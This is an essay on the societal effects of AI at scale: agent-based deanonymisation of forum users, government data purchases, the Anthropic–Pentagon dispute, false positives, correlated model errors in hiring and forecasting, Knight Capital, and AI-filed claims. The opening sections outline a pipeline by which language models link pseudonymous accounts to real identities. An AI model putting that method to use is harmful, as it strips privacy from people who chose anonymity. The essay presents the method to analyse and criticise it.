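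The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Its *recall*, the share of people it identified correctly, was 67%, and its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification, while a human investigator might need hours to do the same work.

Those users had never tried to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. They had to check the names by hand, so they are unsure exactly how many are correct.

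When an agent searches the web, it is hard to tell how much the search engine contributed, so the researchers also ran larger tests on fixed collections. In one, they looked for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Models summarised the accounts, a similarity search produced a shortlist for each profile, and stronger models picked the best match and rated their confidence in it. Accepting only the more confident matches raised precision but lowered recall. The researchers found 55% of the people at 90% precision and 45% at 99%.

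An older method, adapted from a well-known attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1% at either level. The method compares fixed attributes such as employer, city and programming language, so it misses most of what people reveal in passing.

Increasing the number of candidates gave people surprisingly little protection. When it rose from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%. Extending the trend gives about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but 100 million is over a thousand times the largest number tested.

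People who wrote less were much harder to identify. In a test on 9,781 Reddit users, the models had to match people across two sets of forums using only their comments about films. Overall recall was 8.5% at 90% precision. It was 3% for people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Another test split users' Reddit comments into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them. Among 10,000 candidates, the method matched a third of the 5,000 pairs at 99% precision.

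Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high. People who openly link their accounts probably reveal more than people who want to stay hidden, and two halves of one account are more alike than someone's public and secret accounts would be. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. But longer reasoning improved the results, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation.

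A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, so the main change is cost. At these prices, a million attempts would cost $1 million to $4 million, which many companies and any government could afford. Websites can make bulk copying harder. The researchers doubt that AI developers can block the practice, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

### What governments can buy

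A government can start with much better data than forum posts by buying it from *data brokers*, companies that collect and sell records from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public registers. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes many of the purchases by American agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones in the United States, and its analysts need only internal approval to search it. Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Military customers also bought data from a company whose code was inside a weather app, a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The National Security Agency and other agencies have bought records of web traffic.

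The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) uses the term *commercially available information* for data that the general public can also buy. An advisory panel examined intelligence agencies' purchases of this data in a report that ODNI released in 2023. Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data* quotes the panel's finding that the data covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. The panel added that people in anonymised records can often be identified by name. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023) points out that the agencies did not know how much data they were collecting or what they were doing with it.

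ODNI has since tried to organise the purchases. The Intercept (2025) reported that it was looking for a contractor to build a shared portal for the agencies. In September 2026, ODNI published its first report on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) calls on Congress to demand similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

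Local police can also search large amounts of data. Cameras from one company, Flock Safety, record about 20 billion images of vehicles a month, according to Truthout's *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*. That is roughly 70 for every registered vehicle in the country. Officers can search the images by dents or bumper stickers without knowing the number plate. In Lenexa, Kansas, a local activist criticised city officials in an article and became a suspect in a minor vandalism case. Police then used plate readers to track his grocery shopping.

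A collection of joined data is also valuable to thieves. In November 2026, hackers reportedly broke into a system that the CIA and ODNI use to analyse public and commercial data. India TV's *CIA, ODNI hit by cyberattack as hackers breach US intelligence agencies* says nobody has disclosed whether they took anything.

American law does little to restrict these purchases. The main statute on stored communications, from 1986, limits what agencies can demand from phone and internet companies but does not cover data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days of someone's phone location history from the phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that decision narrow and not applicable to data it buys. The ACLU and CDT argue that agencies can therefore buy records they would otherwise need a judge's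 permission to collect.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic tried to restrict one use of such data by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He later gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept.

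The company's chief executive publicly refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) notes that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argues that powerful AI could automatically turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life" on a massive scale. He thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up.

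Experiments by Lermen and colleagues support the technical part of this argument. The experiments used public posts, and phone locations are probably easier to link because only a few location points are needed to single someone out. Amodei's statement doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way.

Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department already had adequate policies and that the quarrel was mostly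 about personalities and politics.

The ACLU and CDT reply that "lawful" is a weak limit when the executive branch interprets the law itself, often in secret. Their best example is the NSA's collection of American phone records. Congress had allowed the government to demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government secretly interpreted "relevant" to cover records of nearly every call in the country, reasoning that a small fraction of them might prove useful later. People who don't know that an agency has searched their records can hardly challenge the search in court.

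The Pentagon has good reason to object to private companies setting public policy. But Congress has not set a policy on this use of AI, so the practical choice in 2026 was between a company's terms and the department's own judgment. Anthropic's terms were a weak safeguard. The district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The terms also covered only one supplier, and Axios reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out analyzing purchased data.

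On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a *supply chain risk*, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The district court in California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

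The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. The majority applied this word to Anthropic's practice of training restrictions into Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter.

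On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

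Both rulings concern the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither settles whether an agency may use AI to search and combine the records it buys. Congress may take up that question, since Democrats won both chambers in November and have signalled that they will examine agencies' AI surveillance tools (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Why more data can mean more false alarms

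The argument for joining all these sources is that more data should give more knowledge. Whether that happens depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing being sought is in the population.

Suppose an agency uses an exceptionally accurate system to screen 300 million people for the 3,000 who are planning a serious crime. The system has a *sensitivity* of 90%, so it flags nine in ten of the people planning a crime, and a *specificity* of 99.9%, so it clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent people.

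| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 299,997 | 299,697,003 | 299,997,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is a real target is

$$\frac{2{,}700}{2{,}700 + 299{,}997} \approx 0.9\%$$

About 111 of every 112 flagged people are innocent, and someone has to check every flag. A flag is still informative, since a flagged person is almost 900 times as likely to be a target as a random member of the public. That might justify a closer look at the person's file, but not an arrest. For half the flags to be right, the system could flag only nine innocent people in a million, a specificity of 99.9991%.

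A second source of data can greatly reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose the agency has another equally accurate test, whose errors are independent of the first test's, and keeps only the people whom both tests flag. That would leave 2,430 targets and about 300 innocent people, so nearly nine in ten flags would be right.

But sources often contain the same mistakes. Two brokers may have bought the same wrong address, or copies of one model may misread a joke in the same way. If half of the false flags come from an error that affects both tests, around 150,000 innocent people remain on the list, and fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

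Adding data sources can reduce false alarms if the system requires several sources to agree before it flags someone, but it increases them if a match in any one source is enough. An agency with more sources can look for more suspicious patterns, such as an unusual journey, a purchase or a contact abroad. Suppose it searches a population of 300 million and flags anyone who fits at least one of ten patterns. If each pattern wrongly catches one innocent person in 1,000, the list grows to about 3 million innocent people.

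It is hard to check that a system is as accurate as this example assumes, because its wrong guesses would be so rare. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one username in 10,000 had a match among the candidates, their method would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. Among 10 million usernames, 1,000 would have a match, and the method would find about 90 of them. To keep its precision at 90%, it could make only about ten wrong guesses across all 10 million.

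The researchers had only 5,000 usernames without a match to test this on. One wrong guess among those would correspond to 2,000 in 10 million, so the reported precision is possible only if the method made no wrong guesses. No errors in 5,000 trials is a good result, but by the usual statistical rule it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about three in 5,000. At that rate there would be some 6,000 wrong guesses for 90 right ones, and precision would be under 2%. An agency looking for 3,000 criminals would have even more trouble testing its system, because it would have few confirmed cases.

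Police already act on flags like these. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. That number covers only publicly known cases, and nobody knows how many correct identifications to compare it with. US Customs and Border Protection also uses software to flag drivers whose travel looks suspicious, so that officers can stop and search them.

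### Where the same reach does good

Screening gives much better results when the thing sought is more common and a false alarm does little harm. Suppose one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank screens a million payments with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. It would flag 900 fraudulent payments and 999 honest ones, so almost half of its flags would be right. A wrongly flagged customer would usually lose a few minutes confirming the payment.

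Drug safety research avoids most of the problem because it studies a medicine rather than any particular patient. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a well-measured case. In a 2005 study in *The Lancet*, David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues linked prescriptions, hospital admissions and death certificates for about 1.4 million patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente in California.

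In a study of 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, the odds of the disease were 1.59 times as high for patients taking rofecoxib as for those taking celecoxib, a similar drug. At high doses of rofecoxib they were 3.58 times as high, though the confidence interval ran from 1.27 to 10.11. A doctor with a few hundred patients could hardly have noticed the difference, because heart attacks are common and an odds ratio of 1.59 implies that more than six in ten of the patients who had one on rofecoxib would also have had one on celecoxib.

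The study used ordinary statistics on tidy records, so its findings came from joining the data, not from AI. Language models could extend such work to doctors' notes and patients' letters, which often mention side effects that nobody has entered in a database. The models would make some mistakes, but one wrong link between a prescription and a heart attack wouldn't get anyone arrested and would make the estimate only slightly less accurate.

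Finding risks faster would also matter. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after the drug had been on the market for five years and a clinical trial had also found a risk to the heart. Graham and colleagues estimated that by then the drug had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

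## When does more of the same action become a different kind of harm?

Some harms add up. Each case of heart disease caused by the drug rofecoxib harmed one more patient in much the same way. Other harms appear only when an action is repeated many times. One number-plate camera shows that a car passed a junction at a certain time, but a network of them can show where the car's owner shops, worships and sleeps.

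McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, call these two patterns "scale is more" and "scale is different". The two law professors think legislators and judges usually consider only the first. As a result, they may overlook harms of the second kind or choose the wrong remedy for them.

### "More" and "different"

In what McKenna and Hartzog call "scale is more," the effects of an activity grow with its amount, though not always in proportion. In "scale is different," new kinds of effect appear beyond a certain amount. Their clearest example is vaccination. Each dose gives one person some protection. Once enough people are vaccinated, the disease can no longer spread easily, which also protects people for whom the vaccine failed. This second effect has a threshold, so giving 80% of the necessary vaccinations doesn't produce 80% of the effect.

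Scale can change the law's answer without being different in this sense. American courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, which compares the burden $B$ of a precaution with the probability $P$ of harm times the size $L$ of the loss. A firm is negligent if it skips a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

If a firm does the same thing ten times as often, the expected loss may rise tenfold, and a precaution that used to cost too much becomes a duty. The harm is still of the same kind, so McKenna and Hartzog count this as "more".

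They describe four ways scale can make a problem different. It can change whom an activity affects. A company with enough data can make predictions about people who never gave it any, because they resemble people who did. Scale can also create new problems. One delivery robot on a pavement is a nuisance, but hundreds could make a neighbourhood unpleasant to walk in. It can undermine an old assumption, such as the belief that scattered public records are harmless because nobody will bother to gather them. And it can change which solutions work. A right to have one's data deleted is useful against one company, but hardly anyone has time to use it against thousands.

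Sometimes scale makes a new solution possible. Electric cars were so quiet that pedestrians didn't hear them coming, so regulators required them to make artificial engine noise. That works only when enough of these cars are on the road for people to learn what the sound means.

The same example shows why a practice sometimes needs less regulation at scale. If almost every car were electric, pedestrians would stop listening for engines and the rule would matter less. McKenna and Hartzog argue more generally that people are unprepared for an unusual practice but have a reason to adapt to a common one. This is convincing for pedestrians, who can look before they cross, but less convincing for a job applicant rejected by an automated system, who usually can't see what she would have to adapt to.

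McKenna and Hartzog accept that the four ways overlap, and that a difference in kind may become clear only after it has appeared. For automated decisions, the kind of harm depends a lot on whether the mistakes happen separately or together.

### A million decisions

Suppose an AI system decides a million compensation claims and gets 1% of them wrong. On average it will make 10,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

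$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 100$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions and $p$ the error rate. The total will then almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300.

A *correlated error* is a mistake that many copies make together because they share weights, data or instructions. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if an error in one claim is no guide to whether there is an error in another, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. The standard deviation becomes

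$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

The average doesn't depend on $\rho$ at all, but the spread depends on it heavily.

| Correlation between any two errors | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 31,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 99,500 |

Even a correlation of one in ten thousand makes the spread ten times as wide, because a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs.

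Because the number of errors can't fall below zero, a standard deviation three times the average means that the system usually makes few errors and occasionally makes a great many. For example, the correlation would be about 0.1 if the system handled ten batches of a million claims each without error and got 11% of the eleventh wrong, perhaps because every copy misread a new form. The average would still be 10,000 errors per batch, but all 110,000 errors would be in the eleventh.

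Most people see a difference between these cases, even though their average outcomes are the same. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) shows why with two bets on a coin toss. The first wins 10 or loses 1, and the second wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but few people would be indifferent between them.

If a ministry handles one batch a year, staff who can reopen 10,300 decisions a year could correct nearly all the independent errors as they arose, but would need more than ten years to correct the errors in the bad batch. But a sudden jump to an 11% error rate is much easier to notice than a steady 1%, so the ministry might find the correlated errors sooner.

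### One applicant, five employers

Errors can also be correlated when several organisations judge the same person. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, each of which screens applications with software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the five systems err independently, the chance of failing everywhere is

$$0.1^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

If all five employers use the same system, and it looks at the same information each time, the chance is one in ten. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 such applicants.

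| | Five independent screeners | One shared screener |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Applicants with at least one | about 41,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants whom all five reject | 1 | 10,000 |

The shared system makes no more mistakes than the separate ones, and it wrongly rejects far fewer people. But all its mistakes fall on the same 10,000 people, who have nowhere else to apply.

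In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision usually isn't a moral concern in itself. If a manager rejects a good application over its typeface, the applicant can try another firm, whose manager will have different quirks. But if the firms share an algorithm that has picked up one quirk, or use different algorithms based on the same data, the applicant may lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. Creel and Hellman think this exclusion is morally serious even when the victims don't belong to any group that discrimination law protects.

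Researchers call this arrangement *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) broadens the idea to cover decision-makers whose different systems share components, and proposes that the more components the systems share, the more often they will fail the same people. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), one cause of monoculture is that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. Large general-purpose models may add to the problem because many products now build on the same few.

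### Do different models make different mistakes?

Organisations can reduce this harm by using different models, but this helps less when the models make the same mistakes, and several studies have found that they often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

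Models from the same company were more alike, as expected. Surprisingly, more accurate models also shared more of their remaining errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this overlap may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models may settle on those. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to be wrong together. But if the pattern continues as models improve, a second model will be less likely to catch the errors that remain.

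*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. When models failed a question about Colombian law, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so voting did little to correct their errors. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. In the test, the majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which model was right.

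Forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If each of $n$ forecasters has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the error of their average forecast has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

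When models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models reduces the typical error by only 8%, and averaging any number of equally correlated models can't reduce it by more than 12%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, averaging three people's estimates would reduce the typical error by 32%.

The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from earlier research that used different questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, an organisation that asks three models for an opinion should not treat their agreement as three separate confirmations.

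### Applicants who share a vendor

Tests like these don't show what happens to real people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has unusually good evidence on this because the screening company pymetrics provided records of 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers.

Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, planning ability and trust. For each type of job, the company trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or didn't. Bommasani and colleagues treat not being recommended as a rejection, since the average position drew 2,404 applications and a recruiter could hardly read them all. The company kept an applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for any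 other job, so one set of poor results could count against someone for most of a year.

On average, the models rejected 42% of applications. If every position rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those who applied for four jobs would get no recommendations. The actual figure was 10%. Among those who applied for ten jobs, about one in 6,000 would get no recommendations, but the actual figure was 4%. Bommasani and colleagues' own baseline allows for some positions being more selective than others, and the observed rate exceeded it at every number of applications.

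Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants who failed at every firm they applied to was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani's team suggests that the extra rejections in their own data may therefore be a feature of centralised screening.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers designed the experiment's fictitious applicants to be equally appealing apart from details such as name, age and club membership. Real applicants differ in ability, so five careful employers who had no contact with each other would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues say they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. Their data does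 show that outcomes were strongly linked across employers, which most applicants would have had no way of knowing.

### Does monoculture leave more people out?

Another weakness of the calculation with five employers is that it assumes each employer accepts everyone who passes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that employers normally have a fixed number of jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job, however the employers choose.

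Their smallest example has three candidates and two firms, each of which hires one person. If the firms share one ranking, candidate C misses out only when she comes last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C misses out in 12 of them, so her chance of being left out is a third in both cases. Even under the shared ranking, a candidate rejected by the first firm can still be hired by the second, which takes the runner-up.

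Hedden and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to groups. A shared algorithm with an extreme bias could exclude every member of a group. Separate algorithms make that less likely, but they can also leave out a whole group by accident, even if none ranks the group last. Which system is worse depends on what one assumes about the algorithms, and Hedden and Raghavan don't think any one assumption is clearly the most realistic.

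Kim and colleagues found both harms and benefits when they simulated firms hiring with similar language models. In the first simulation, models ranked applicants for 20 firms, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. In the second simulation, each firm had one job to fill. The applicants who found work did best when all the firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could take the one they liked most. The firms did best when each used one of the latest models. These were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate, so accuracy seems to have helped the firms more than variety did.

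The argument about fixed numbers is a good reply for jobs, but not for every decision. A ministry that owes compensation to everyone who qualifies has no fixed number of payments. If its system wrongly refuses one claim, nobody else gets the money. The same is true of a false fraud alert or a mistaken arrest. In these cases, the calculation with five screeners applies in full.

Even for jobs, it matters whether the same people are left out each time, as well as how many. The example with three candidates covers one round of hiring. If firms hire every year and the shared ranking stays the same, C may come last every time, whereas separate rankings would sometimes put someone else last. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, an American whom one employer after another turned down. He eventually learned that they were all using the same test, which seems to have marked him down because of a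 mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Different algorithms pick up different things about candidates, and a single one may keep choosing familiar types instead of trying people whose performance is harder to predict. One could combine many algorithms into a shared system that performs at least as well as they do separately, but Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is feasible. The vote on Colombian law gives reason to doubt that it is, at least with the simplest way of combining them.

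### Good advice, given a million times

Copies can also do harm together without any of them making a mistake. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in New York's Central Park. That person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies give a million people the same advice on the same day, the park becomes terribly crowded. Each recommendation would have been good on its own.

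Some researchers conclude that an AI system should have *scope sensitivity*, meaning that its behaviour should depend on how many copies are running and where. Each copy should usually be more cautious when more copies are running. It therefore needs information about roughly how many others there are, either from the copies themselves or from the people who oversee them.

Suppose a park can comfortably hold 50,000 visitors and a million people ask where to have lunch. If each copy has both numbers, it can recommend the park with 5% probability and otherwise suggest somewhere else. If everyone follows the advice, about 50,000 people will come, with a standard deviation of only about 220. The copies don't have to share information about individual users, but their random choices must be independent, because if they all used the same random number, either everyone would go to the park or nobody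 would.

A developer may know how many copies of its own model are running but not what its competitors' models are recommending. If the models make similar recommendations, together they could still give more of the same life advice than a society can absorb. That limit is also much harder to estimate than how many people fit in a park.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a fictional advice bot. In a six-month trial, users are happy with it and almost never regret taking its advice. It later becomes so popular that more than half of people in their twenties use it. The bot often suggests that users get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. One person who hears this may think about quitting a job and then forget the idea, but when a group of friends all hear it, they encourage each other, and many of them leave work or college together. The trial could not have revealed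 this problem because it didn't recruit groups of friends. Real trials can have the same weakness, since a developer can test advice on a thousand separate people without learning what happens when everyone they know gets it too.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Speed can turn a small fault into a very large one before anyone can stop it. On August 1, 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, led to millions of unintended trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

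Knight used a program that divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the setting activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted.

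The server received 212 customer orders and turned them into 4 million trades over about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The loss brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

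Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff could see the unwanted shares piling up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to the program sending the orders, so the trading continued.

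The damage from a fault like this is roughly the number of errors per minute times the minutes until someone stops it. Forty-five minutes is not long for people to find a puzzling fault, and a human trader who forgot that an order was complete could have done only modest damage in that time. The SEC concluded that, without proper controls, speed can turn a "manageable error into an extreme event". If Knight's staff had been twice as fast, there would still have been about 2 million bad trades, but an automatic limit could have stopped the program within seconds.

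The case also fits McKenna and Hartzog's distinction. The bad trades were each small and similar, but together they had effects that no single trade could have had. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Investors with no connection to Knight therefore bought or sold at distorted prices.

Knight's program was ordinary software, not AI, but the same arithmetic would apply to an AI system that could pay compensation. In the water review, Consult sorted about 400 responses a minute. If a system made payments at that pace and every one was wrong, it would have paid about 18,000 people in 45 minutes.

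### What a shared system has in its favour

A single system is easier to examine than hundreds of separate decision-makers. Hedden and Raghavan argue that when all hiring follows one ranking, an investigator who suspects discrimination knows where to look. With many algorithms, the result depends on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

In the hiring study, for example, Bommasani and colleagues wanted to find out whether any applicant would be rejected by every model. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 random applicants through 495 of its models, a test nobody could have run with 495 hiring managers. They got usable results for 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each of them.

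The records also showed a racial disparity in some positions that did not appear in the overall figures. American regulators may investigate when one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes the test. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, about one in ten failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. An earlier analysis by the company's researchers had reported only the combined figures. A shared system makes such disparities easier to find, but only if the vendor lets people examine the records and they check each position separately.

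Once someone has found a mistake, the developer or deployer can correct it in every copy. If Consult's list of themes left out a common complaint, the ministry could add it and sort all the responses again within hours. Retraining thousands of clerks would take much longer, and some would keep making the mistake. But an update that introduces a mistake spreads just as easily, and a correction doesn't always undo the harm. If an employer's screening software wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer may hire someone else before fixing it.

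Five human judges replacing shared software would not be perfectly independent either. People are inconsistent, as the human reviewers in Consult's trials were, but they are also biased, often in the same direction. A prejudice that many employers hold can therefore exclude someone from many jobs without shared software. *Picking on the Same Person* notes that hiring managers at different companies often agreed with each other long before they had algorithms. In the experiment with fictitious applications, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for about 7% of positions.

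Inconsistency does have one advantage, which is that it gives people a second chance. The price is that two people with identical cases get different answers. Hedden and Raghavan describe a proposal by Kathleen Creel to keep the second chance by having each firm add some randomness of its own. Suppose five employers share a screener that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and each employer lets through one rejected application in five at random. A wrongly rejected applicant would then fail at all five with a probability of

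$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The share of qualified people who fail everywhere would fall from 10% to about 3.3%, but the employers would also let through a fifth of the applicants the software had rightly rejected. That is a minor drawback if a recruiter then spends a few minutes reading each application, but a serious one if the next step is a job offer.

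## What happens to courts and public offices when filing a claim costs almost nothing?

Members of the public can use copies of a model to write to councils, tribunals and courts, just as employers can use them to screen applicants. Many public services are affordable only because applying takes effort and many people who could apply never do. AI removes most of that effort, but an official still has to read each application. If claims arrive faster than the office can decide them, everyone waits longer, including people with good claims.

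### Effort as a filter

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, describe the choice to file with a simple model. A person has a claim worth $v$ and would win it without a lawyer with probability $\pi$. Writing it takes time and trouble worth $d$. Leaving aside the option of hiring a lawyer, the person files if

$$\pi v > d$$

Suppose a claim is worth £500 and takes ten hours to draft, and the claimant values her time at £25 an hour. She files only if her chance of winning is above 50%. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, she files if her chance is above 5%. The new claimants would include people with a 45% chance of winning as well as people with a 6% chance.

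The effort of filing a claim has always been a poor test of its merit. Someone who finds official English difficult might need 30 hours to write a letter claiming £500. If her time is worth £25 an hour, the letter costs her £750, so she would give up the claim even if she were certain to win.

Demand tends to rise when access gets easier. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites a Boston app for requesting city services that led to 33% more reports. It also notes that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so a rise in valid claims alone could exceed the budget.

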